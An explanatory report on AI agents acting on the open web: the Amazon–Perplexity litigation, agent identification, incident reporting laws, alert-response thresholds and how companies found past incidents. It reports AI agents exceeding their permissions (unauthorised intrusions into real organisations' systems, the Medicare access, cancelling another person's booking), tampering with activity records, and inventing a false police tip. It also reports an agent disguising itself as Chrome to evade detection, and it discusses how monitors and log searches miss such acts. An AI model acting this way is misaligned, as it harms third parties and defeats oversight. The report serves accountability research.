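Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, the AI browser that Brave's researchers had hijacked earlier that year. Amazon knew that Perplexity had made the agent on its site, and the dispute was over whether Perplexity was responsible for the agent's visits. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleged that Comet disguised itself as Google Chrome while its agent entered customers' accounts and bought things for them. Retail Insight Network reports Amazon's claim that it first detected Comet in August 2025 and that Perplexity then released new versions to avoid detection. If so, Amazon could detect the agent only until Perplexity's next update.

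In March 2026, a federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon's site, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the order and then overturned it on 4 August. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes the decision as the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms.

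The decision depended on how Comet's agent works. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* explains that the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The agent takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions such as where to click. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly.

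The main law in the case, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The court treated the agent as a tool and held that the user was the one accessing Amazon. It also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

The court limited its ruling to this law and this evidence. McCarthy (2026) notes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable for its agent's actions in other ways, and said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments on the post, the law professor Eric Goldman asked whether Amazon might now bring claims against Perplexity's users. A customer who asked an agent to find cheaper batteries probably wouldn't expect to be liable for how it behaved on the site.

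The Ninth Circuit left its decision in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge suggested that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026).

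In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December, the judge dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but allowed the claims about Perplexity's agent on iPhones and iPads to continue, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*. Amazon still has to prove those claims. If the mobile agent reaches Amazon from Perplexity's own servers, the appeals court's reasoning about who accesses the site may not apply to it. Responsibility for the same purchase could then depend on whether the customer used a laptop or a phone.

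Amazon has also blocked Meta's agent, Muse. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the block began on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' passwords. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment details. Customers who sent Muse to the site saw a notice about an "unauthorized AI agent", so Amazon could evidently recognise at least some of its visits without Muse identifying itself. The notices don't show how many agent visits Amazon missed, or how many human shoppers saw the notice by mistake.

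### Anonymity, small developers and gatekeepers

Identifiers can expose the people behind agents. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents do most of a person's shopping, reading and writing, information about the agents is close to being information about the person. A permanent identifier for each user's agent would let websites combine their records and track that user across the web.

Meunier and Major acknowledge that signing reduces anonymity, and recommend keys that represent a company or a role instead of an individual. All the customers of one hosted agent could then share a key. The company would still know which customer each request came from, and Chan and colleagues suggest releasing that information only when someone shows a compelling need or an independent adjudicator approves. This is a sensible compromise for hosted agents, but it does little to protect the anonymity of someone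 who runs an agent alone, since a key with only one user identifies that user's activity wherever the key appears.

Small developers could lose out if websites admit only agents from well-known companies. Signing is cheap, and a developer needs a web address and a key but no advance arrangement with each site. Buying a dedicated block of internet addresses, an existing way to make an agent recognisable, costs far more. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free security certificates, as a model for keeping identifiers open to everyone.

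A Let's Encrypt certificate helps a browser connect securely to a site even if the site has no reputation, but a shop deciding whether to let an agent spend customers' money will want to know more than the agent's address. The Web Bot Auth draft doesn't specify how an agent earns trust, so a new developer could sign every request correctly and still be turned away because shops admit only agents from five large companies.

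Large websites could use identifiers to shut out competitors. Perplexity argued that Amazon wanted to block its agent because agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising. The ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute supported Perplexity's appeal in *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), as did Mozilla and others in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). Amazon replies that apps that buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect those businesses' decisions not to take part. It says food delivery apps have the same obligations to restaurants.

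Amazon has a good case for requiring agents to identify themselves, but a weaker one for an unlimited right to refuse them. A shop needs to know when software is placing orders, if only to investigate mistakes. But a customer may have good reason to want an agent that ignores the shop's advertising, and once an agent identifies itself, the shop can block it with a single rule. Developers who expect this will be tempted to keep presenting their agents as Chrome. They would probably adopt disclosure faster if large platforms had to give a reason, such as a security problem, for refusing an agent that identifies itself.

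Companies that sit between agents and websites could also become gatekeepers. The draft lets a site leave signature checks to an intermediary such as Cloudflare, so one company's default settings could determine which agents reach many sites. Any site can still check signatures itself. The draft includes no shared blocklist, but it doesn't prevent an intermediary from creating one.

To limit these risks, Chan and colleagues suggest starting with voluntary standards and requiring identifiers only for riskier services or for business use. An open-source charting library would probably not count as a riskier service. They also suggest that courts could consider the use of identifiers when deciding whether someone who runs their own agent is liable for harm. That would give operators like the one behind MJ Rathbun a reason to identify their agents, provided they thought someone could find them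 even without identifiers.

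## Collecting reports from people who are harmed, and the legal duties to report

Scott Shambaugh knew that an agent had attacked him, and other people learned of it because he wrote about it publicly. Most people whom an agent harms from a distance either don't know that an agent did it or don't write about it publicly. If the agent's maker also misses the harm, nobody records it.

### Why scattered harm goes unreported

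Each person's loss is often too small to pursue. If a faulty shopping agent costs 200,000 people €5 each, the total is €1 million, but few people would spend an hour trying to recover €5. A company that lost €1 million to an internal agent would investigate.

The cause of the harm is also hard to see. Someone whose reservation disappears will probably blame the booking site rather than the AI agent. People can also fail to notice that they were harmed, like the Claude users who gave high ratings to conversations that had misled them.

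Someone who does suspect an agent then has to find out who runs it or which company provides it. Even if they succeed, filing a complaint takes work and mostly helps the agent's future victims. Participants in NIST's workshops pointed out that providers have little reason to make up for this.

Each of these obstacles further reduces the number of people who complain. Suppose an agent harms 10,000 people. If half of them notice, a fifth of those suspect an agent, a quarter of those can identify the provider, and a tenth of those complain, the provider would receive 25 complaints. These proportions are invented, but they show why a better complaint form has limited effect. If it doubled the share of people who complain once they have identified the provider, the provider would hear from only 50 people.

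### A complaint about a lost place at the gym

In the case Simon Willison published, an OpenClaw agent moved its user up a gym's waiting list by cancelling another member's place. Suppose this happened in Lyon and the woman who lost her place wanted to complain.

She would probably contact the gym first. Staff could put her back on the list, but their records would show an ordinary cancellation, so they might assume she had pressed the wrong button. If the system recorded which login sent the request, staff could trace it to the other member. They might also discover that their software let any member cancel anyone's booking. She could report that weakness to France's data protection regulator, but her complaint would be about the gym, not the agent.

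If the other member admitted using OpenClaw with a hosted Claude model, she could contact OpenClaw's developers and Anthropic. The developers would have no record of the session. Anthropic's log might contain the agent's statement that the reservation belonged to someone else, but its staff would need to know the account or have a good description of the request to find it. Anthropic would also have good reason not to show her another customer's conversation.

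The EU's AI Act gives her another option. Future of Life Institute's *Article 85* reproduces the rule that anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, a national body that checks whether products comply with the law. She doesn't have to be a customer. The authority must take her complaint into account in its surveillance work, but a lost place in a gym class probably doesn't involve a breach of the Act. In some countries she might not know where to send a complaint, because only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their authorities in June 2026, according to the news site Forkast.

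*Regulating AI Agents* notes that the Act contains no private right of action, so she couldn't sue under it either. She could sue the other member under ordinary national law, but the only harm she could claim for is a missed gym class.

A consumer organisation has more reason to act because it can combine many small losses. Article 110 adds the Act to the laws under which such organisations can bring representative actions for groups of consumers. The article has applied since 27 July 2026, according to the text of the amending regulation in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The organisation would still need to find a breach of the Act and learn that many people had the same problem. It is more likely to learn this if the reports go to one place.

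### Three incident databases

Three public collections gather reports of AI incidents from around the world. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Researchers at MIT run the AI Incident Tracker.

| Collection | Source | What it includes | Reliance on news |
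|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone can submit a report; editors review it and group reports of the same event | Alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated | Heavy, since most entries rest on published articles |
| OECD monitor | Software that scans news coverage and groups articles | Events in which AI led to harm, and "hazards" in which it plausibly could | Almost complete |
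| MIT tracker | Entries in the AI Incident Database, which a language model sorts by cause, type of risk and severity | Whatever the AI Incident Database includes | Inherited from the AI Incident Database |

The MIT tracker can help show whether a larger share of recorded incidents is severe, but its count isn't independent of the AI Incident Database's, so adding the two totals would count the same events twice.

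The AI Incident Database includes the case of an agent deleting Summer Yue's emails, probably because she works on AI alignment at Meta, which made the story attractive to journalists. If an agent did the same to a florist, she would probably complain to friends or the software's developers, and no newspaper would cover it. She could submit her own report, but the database's editors would have little published evidence to check it against.

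The number of incidents can also rise because more people use agents, or because more journalists write about them. If governments linked incident data to usage data, as Stein and colleagues propose, they could tell whether a product had become more harmful or only more popular.

### Estimating the total from two lists

When two lists cover the same kind of event, the overlap between them gives a rough estimate of how many events both lists missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The formula is:

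estimated total = (incidents on list A × incidents on list B) / incidents on both

Suppose list A has 200 incidents, list B has 150, and 30 are on both. List A then contains 20% of list B's incidents. If it also contains 20% of all incidents, there were 1,000 in total. The two lists contain 320 different incidents, so about 680 are on neither. With only 30 shared incidents, chance alone gives the estimated total a 95% range of roughly 700 to 1,250.

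The formula assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. That is a poor assumption when both lists depend on the news. Suppose there were 10,000 incidents and journalists covered 1,000 of them. List A includes 200 of the covered incidents and list B includes 150. If the two selections are independent, about 30 incidents will appear on both lists, and the formula will give 1,000, which is the number of incidents that reached the news but only a tenth of the true total.

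Even the estimate of how many incidents reached the news may be too low, because a famous incident is likely to appear on both lists. Suppose 60 incidents were front-page stories, and list A included half of them and list B 40%. The same totals (200 on list A, 150 on list B and 30 on both) would then fit about 1,250 incidents covered in the news.

Some mistakes push the estimate up. If the lists shared 40 incidents but a researcher failed to match ten of them because the descriptions differed, the estimate would be 1,000 instead of 750. Hazards on the OECD's list that would never qualify for the other list also raise the estimate, so a researcher should apply one inclusion rule to both lists before counting the overlap. More consistent records would also help. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* describes an effort to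 align EU reporting with the OECD's monitor and its common reporting framework.

A second list that doesn't depend on journalists would improve the estimate more. Complaints to consumer organisations or banks' records of disputed card payments might work for shopping agents. But people who never notice a loss won't appear on those lists either, so the estimate would probably still be too low.

### How medicines regulators collect reports

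The UK started its Yellow Card scheme for side effects in 1964, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects. Doctors, pharmacists and patients can now report a suspected reaction without having to prove that the medicine caused it. In the United States, a manufacturer must report a serious and unexpected reaction within 15 days of learning about it.

Most side effects still go unreported. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. Regulators can learn from incomplete reports anyway by comparing products. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

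ratio = share of a product's reports that mention a problem / share of other products' reports that mention it

Suppose a regulator received 200 reports about one personal agent, and 24 of them (12%) concerned messages to strangers. For all other agents combined, the figure was 60 of 2,000 reports (3%). The ratio of the two shares is 4, high enough to justify asking the company about its messaging tool. The ratio doesn't measure how often the agent messages strangers, and a single news story could raise it by prompting more people to report the same problem.

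Harm from an agent is harder to report than harm from a medicine. A patient usually has a box with the drug's name on it and a doctor who knows what they took. The woman in Lyon never used the agent that cancelled her place. A reporting scheme for agents would have to accept reports from people who suspect an agent but can't name it. It could ask for the time, the website, the text of any message and any agent identifier, then pass these details to companies that might have a matching log. The companies could search their logs and answer the regulator without showing the complainant anyone's conversations.

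In a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for clear processes inside organisations for escalating concerns and reporting incidents. They include this under mental health and consumer protection, and separately recommend shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI. Several governments now require some reporting, mostly of severe harm.

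### Which reporting laws cover consumer agents

The table shows the main duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of the most powerful models, while California's SB 243 and China's rules cover AI that acts like a companion.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | General-purpose consumer agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Provider of a high-risk system, which must keep a monitoring plan | Having the system on the market | Continuous | Inside only if high-risk |
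| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Inside only if high-risk |
| EU general-purpose AI code | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Serious incident involving the model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Inside if the agent uses such a model |
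| SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Inside if the agent uses such a model, but ordinary harms don't count |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developer of a large frontier model | Safety incident, defined much as in SB 53 | 72 hours | As for SB 53 |
| SB 243 | Operator of a companion chatbot | None; the operator reports yearly | Annually from 1 July 2027 | Inside if the agent can sustain a social relationship, unless an exemption applies |
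| China's rules, as drafted in December 2025 | Provider of a human-like service | Launch, or reaching 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users | Safety assessment when a trigger occurs | Outside unless the agent offers emotional interaction |

### When an agent counts as high-risk in the EU

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform in use, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), covers death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The cases of Yue's emails and the gym place would almost certainly not meet this definition, but an agent emptying someone's savings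 account might.

Under Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, the general deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days after the provider, or where applicable the "deployer", becomes aware of it. Someone who uses an agent for private purposes isn't a deployer under the Act, so for a personal agent the 15 days start when the provider finds out. A provider with poor monitoring may never find out, which Article 72 is meant to prevent by making monitoring compulsory.

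After reporting an incident, the provider has to investigate it. It must also tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that might affect a later investigation of the cause. A company that updates its agent every week would need to keep the old version and its settings.

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. The Act's Annex III lists high-risk uses such as recruitment and education. It doesn't list booking flights, but a personal agent that books flights can also sort job applications. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 effectively presume that broadly marketed, multi-purpose systems have high-risk purposes, according to DLA Piper (2026). To avoid this, a provider must exclude such uses clearly and consistently in all its documents, and a line in the terms of service may not be enough.

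Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) adds that foreseeable misuse doesn't by itself become part of a system's intended purpose. A company that markets its agent only for travel could therefore stay out of the high-risk category, even if a user screens job applicants with it. Companies that advertise an agent for almost anything will find it harder to stay out. When several agents feed information into a decision-making system, the draft guidelines classify them all together as one system.

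### Postponed dates and earlier products

In July 2026, the EU postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set most of the requirements for them. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by existing safety laws, such as medical devices. The amending regulation did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter.

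As a result, sources disagree about when reporting starts. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, says the duty to report serious incidents begins on the two postponed dates. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* says that Articles 72 and 73 have applied to AI in some regulated products since 2 August 2026. The first reading seems more workable, because a provider can hardly report as the maker of a high-risk system before the rules for identifying such systems apply. The disagreement matters little for personal agents, because they would normally become high-risk through Annex III, and under both accounts providers of Annex III systems don't have to report before December 2027.

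If a company releases an agent before the high-risk rules apply, the rules will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. Companies often replace the model inside an agent, so coverage will often depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring plans, which could leave providers only three months to use it before the first deadline.

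### Reports from the model's provider

The EU's separate rules for general-purpose models already affect many consumer agents. The National Law Review reports that the July changes did not delay these rules, including those on reporting and systemic risk. They apply to the provider of a powerful model whether or not the agent built on it is high-risk.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how providers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the 24 signatories that *Regulating AI Agents* counts, but Meta has refused to sign. Meta still has to follow the Act itself. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists these deadlines:

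- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must then send an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Mental health is included, which is important for personal agents because a user could come to serious harm through conversation alone.

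A model provider that hosts the agent can investigate harm using the full trace. If a start-up built the agent, the provider depends on the start-up or the victim to report the loss. The provider is unlikely to hear about harm involving downloaded models, and smaller models may fall outside the systemic-risk rules. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that the Commission's first guidance on Article 73 is for providers and deployers of high-risk systems, so it doesn't address these cases.

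### California, New York and China

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law defines frontier models partly by the amount of computation used to train them. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. A catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A faulty shopping agent that cost 200,000 people €5 each would cause €1 million in losses, roughly a thousandth of the property-damage threshold.

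The law also requires the office to set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents. Affected third parties can therefore use it without being customers, but the same high threshold applies. Even the intrusion into Hugging Face might not qualify. Some of the agents tried to tamper with their activity records, but deceiving the developer counts only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

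New York's RAISE Act will shorten the deadline to 72 hours when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that both states base their heaviest duties on the developer's characteristics, so they avoid the difficult question in EU law of what an agent is for. But a small company can then release a dangerous agent without coming under these rules.

SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A personal agent that manages a calendar and also chats about the user's loneliness may not be exempt. From July 2027, operators must report how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year, along with their procedures for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. The number of referrals doesn't measure harm.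 SB 243 also lets anyone injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000, which gives people a reason to sue even when their losses are small.

China's rules on human-like interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. The December 2025 draft covered services that imitate a person's character and communication style and interact emotionally with users. If a user explicitly mentioned suicide, the draft required a human to take over the conversation and the provider to contact a guardian or emergency contact. That report would go to someone who knows the user rather than to a regulator counting incidents. An agent that only books flights would fall outside these rules, but it could be covered if it were given a flirtatious personality.

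None of these laws would require anyone to report the cancelled gym place, or a €5 loss repeated 200,000 times. The people harmed would have to rely on consumer and data protection law, or on a provider that chose to look for such harms.

### Whether regulators can use the reports

*Regulating AI Agents* argues that European regulators lack the capacity to monitor agents after release. In late 2025, the EU's AI Office had 125 staff spread over six units, short of its goal of 140. By comparison, METR employs 30 people and works almost entirely on the risks of agents. The paper puts senior technical salaries at the AI Office at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute. It also found no clear plan for how the office would get the computing power to test advanced models.

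The comparison with METR is imperfect because METR runs its own tests, while a regulator can order a company to provide evidence. The July changes gave the AI Office more ways to get evidence. It now has sole responsibility for most agents whose model and software come from the same company, and for AI built into very large platforms. It can inspect premises, demand access to a system, appoint outside experts and act on a complaint from the public. It can also impose penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day the company refuses to comply. The regulation promises the office "adequate resources", but the ordinary budget process determines the amount.

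More staff would do less to address the paper's other objection, which is that companies report mostly before release and at intervals afterwards, while an agent's risks change whenever it gets a new tool or someone uses it in a new setting. An accurate report can be out of date within weeks. The duty to report incidents helps only if the provider can establish a likely causal link, and the paper points out that the evidence may be divided between the model, the tools and the companies that run them. It recommends giving regulators a continuing view of how agents behave. Regular statistics from providers, with independently measured error rates, would be one way to do this.

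There has been little enforcement so far. No regulator appears to have publicly fined a company for a late or missing incident report under any of the laws in the table, and several of the duties have not yet taken effect.

Slow procedures could also undermine an investigation before it starts. If a national authority suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision, it can ask the office to look into it. The office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. OpenAI, for example, keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for no more than 30 days by default. The office can order a company to preserve its data, but unless it does so early, the records that could confirm a complaint may be gone before the office replies.

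## Acting on an alert, and finding what the alerts missed

A regulator may take months to decide whether to look into a complaint, but a company that hosts an agent can respond to an alert within seconds. An accurate alert protects nobody unless the company acts on it, but if the company overreacts, an innocent user can lose their account or get a visit from the police.

### Responses in order of severity

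A service has roughly six possible responses, which need increasingly strong evidence as the consequences for the user become more serious.

| Response | Evidence needed | Cost of a mistake | Route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user to confirm | A weak signal, such as a payee who appears in a web page but not in the request | A few seconds, though users who see too many questions stop reading them | The user answers the question |
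| Pause the action | A stronger signal before an action that is hard to undo | A missed deadline or a sold-out ticket | A quick review at the user's request |
| Limit the agent's tools | Repeated signals, or one clear breach of the boundary | The agent can't do part of its job, perhaps for days | The user explains, and a reviewer restores the tool |
| Suspend the account | Evidence against that particular account, read by a person | Lost work, files and paid service | A written reason, and review by someone who didn't make the decision |
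| Warn those affected | A trace showing that the agent's action reached them | Needless alarm, and possible exposure of the user's private affairs | The user can ask the company to correct the warning |
| Refer to the authorities | A specific risk of serious harm, judged by trained staff | A police visit or an investigation of an innocent person | Usually none beforehand; a complaint to the company or the police afterwards |

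A service can combine several responses to an alert. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a classifier that Anthropic built for its own test environments, which blocks a suspicious action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. After a cybercrime operation by public users, Anthropic banned the accounts, built a classifier for similar activity and gave the authorities technical details of the attack (Anthropic, 2025).

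A simple formula helps to match the response to the evidence. If c is the cost of acting wrongly and b is the harm prevented by acting rightly, a response is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above:

p = c / (b + c)

If an unnecessary confirmation costs €0.05 worth of the user's attention and a useful one prevents a €50 loss, the service should ask for confirmation whenever the chance of harm is above about 0.1%. In the earlier example of 10 million sessions, 0.9% of the sessions that the cheap check flagged were harmful, so it would make sense to ask in every flagged session.

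If wrongly suspending an account costs its owner €300 and rightly suspending one prevents €700 of harm, the threshold is 30%. After the second model in that example, 45% of flagged sessions were harmful, so the formula would allow automatic suspension even though most of the suspended users would have done nothing wrong. The formula lets benefits to some people outweigh losses to others, which is a poor basis for closing accounts. The service could instead pause the action and have someone read the trace.

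### The flagged messages in Raine v. OpenAI

These responses work less well when the person at risk is the user. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems tracked the conversations as they happened and flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. It also alleges that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that no safety mechanism ended the conversations or notified his parents.

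OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 response, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use. Both sides' figures could be right, since a model can keep recommending help without any person learning that a user needs it.

According to the complaint, the last photo he sent also scored zero for self-harm risk. But if the other figures are accurate, OpenAI had more than enough signals to act without that photo. For example, a rule could have sent his account to trained staff after three high-confidence flags in a week. The rule would have to count flags across the whole account, because a system that responds to each message separately may give the same advice for the 300th flag as for the first.

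Suspending the account of someone in crisis could leave them more isolated. It might be better to connect them with a person or, if they are a child, to contact a parent. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can notify a parent if a teenager appears to be in acute distress. The controls work only if the parent and teenager have linked their accounts. Mistakes can be serious here too, since some teenagers are in distress because of their parents.

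### The Tumbler Ridge account and referrals to police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over descriptions of gun violence, and that staff had debated whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't report it to the police, because it didn't see the credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others that its rules then required. It contacted the police after the attack.

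The monitoring system had found the account and staff had looked at it eight months before the attack. OpenAI banned the account but later discovered that the attacker had opened a second one.

OpenAI described new referral rules in a letter to the Canadian government in late February. It said it had made its criteria more flexible, because someone who poses a risk may never tell ChatGPT the target, means and timing of an attack. It also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. OpenAI said that under the new rules it would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

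A referral might not have prevented the attack. Police already knew of the attacker. They had visited the home over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. But they might have treated a new report more seriously because of that history, which OpenAI's staff couldn't see.

Looser criteria will also refer more people who pose no danger to the police, since novelists and worried relatives also write to chatbots about shootings. Suppose one in a million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users met the new criteria. That would be 800 referrals a week, and if one in 100 of those users planned violence, 792 of the referrals would be about people who did not. In 2025, O'Reilly, a technology publisher, ran a commentary warning that AI systems that report people could end up criminalising curiosity and harming people who think differently.

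One terrible case isn't enough to show where the threshold should be. OpenAI would also need to know how many other accounts it had banned for similar messages and how many of their owners went on to hurt someone. It has the first number, but only the police could supply the second.

The Raine and Tumbler Ridge cases both involved members of the public using a chatbot, not an agent acting through tools. An agent's trace could give reviewers better evidence because it shows purchases and bookings as well as words. That might help them distinguish someone planning an attack from someone writing about one, but staff would also read more about innocent users' lives.

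### The batch that Anthropic's log search missed

In both cases, the company's systems had raised an alert. To find harms that didn't trigger an alert, a company has to search its old logs.

Anthropic began reviewing its past test runs on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. Within a day, staff had identified three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed anything.

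Anthropic had stored the evidence all along but looked at it only after a competitor's disclosure prompted it to. The company admits that it monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews only on a sample of transcripts afterwards. In a commentary on the case, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler writes that the company whose agent caused the harm may hold the only useful record and have no reason to check it until something outside prompts it to.

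The AI agent that Anthropic used to search for the relevant transcripts missed a batch from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the batch in August while assembling transcripts for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the model gained administrator-level access to another organisation's system and read one person's personal information. Nobody intervened, and the session ended only when the model used up its computing budget.

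Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The recall of a log search depends on which logs it includes as well as on how well it reads them:

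overall recall = share of harmful sessions searched × recall within those sessions

If a search covers 80% of harmful sessions and identifies 90% of those it covers, its recall is 72%. Anthropic's first search found three of the four incidents now known, or 75%, and missed the fourth because it didn't cover that transcript. Its true recall is lower if any incidents remain undiscovered.

The larger search found all four incidents again, which is encouraging but weak evidence of high recall. A search with 47% recall would still find all four about 5% of the time, so at 95% confidence the result rules out only recall below about 47%. Anthropic also knew about the four incidents when it designed the search.

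This method would be harder to use on a consumer service. Internet access was a useful warning sign in tests that were supposed to be offline, but a personal agent routinely visits websites. Selecting sessions by internet access would pick out nearly all of them, so the first stage would need a different signal, such as a payment without a matching confirmation.

### The Medicare portal and the false police tip

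In June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed Australia's Medicare website without authorisation. According to The Indian Express, its task was to synthesise publicly available data on medical spending. OpenAI learned of the access in August and reported it in September. By early October, it had informed more than 100 organisations of potential unauthorised activity by its agents. The word "potential" suggests that OpenAI sent some warnings before it had established what happened. Some of those may turn out to be false alarms, but an early warning lets an organisation check its logs before they expire.

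Anthropic made another late discovery that autumn. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended action. In one case, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website. The report does not name the organisations involved, but Philadelphia's police department said it had received one such form.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form for tips about unsolved murders to claim that it had seen someone matching a description near the scene. The police system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. According to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic said it had discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. It told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

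The agent had been generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude was instructed not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A monitor that checked only those written rules could easily have let the tip through, because whether it was "destructive" was a matter of judgement. Anthropic stopped the test process and added another check for future tests.

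On the day Anthropic published its report, US officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties of security incidents, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. This requirement should shorten the nine days between discovery and warning, but it can't shorten the 72 days Anthropic took to discover the problem.

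| Incident | Setting | When it happened | When the company found it | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Claude intrusions | Testing, without the usual cyber safeguards | From April 2026 | 24 July | Up to nearly four months |
| Fourth Claude intrusion | Testing, without the usual cyber safeguards | January 2026 | August | Six to eight months |
| Medicare website | Not stated in The Indian Express' account | June 2026 | August | One to three months |
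| False police tip | Automated testing on live websites | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 72 days |

None of these cases shows how often consumer agents cause harm. Anthropic's first search found incidents in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500, but the models in those runs had instructions to break into computers and lacked safeguards that the public versions have. Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The police tip is more relevant to consumer products because browser agents routinely fill in web forms. It shows that a model can invent a witness statement without anyone asking it to deceive the police, but there is no count of how many forms Claude filled in correctly.

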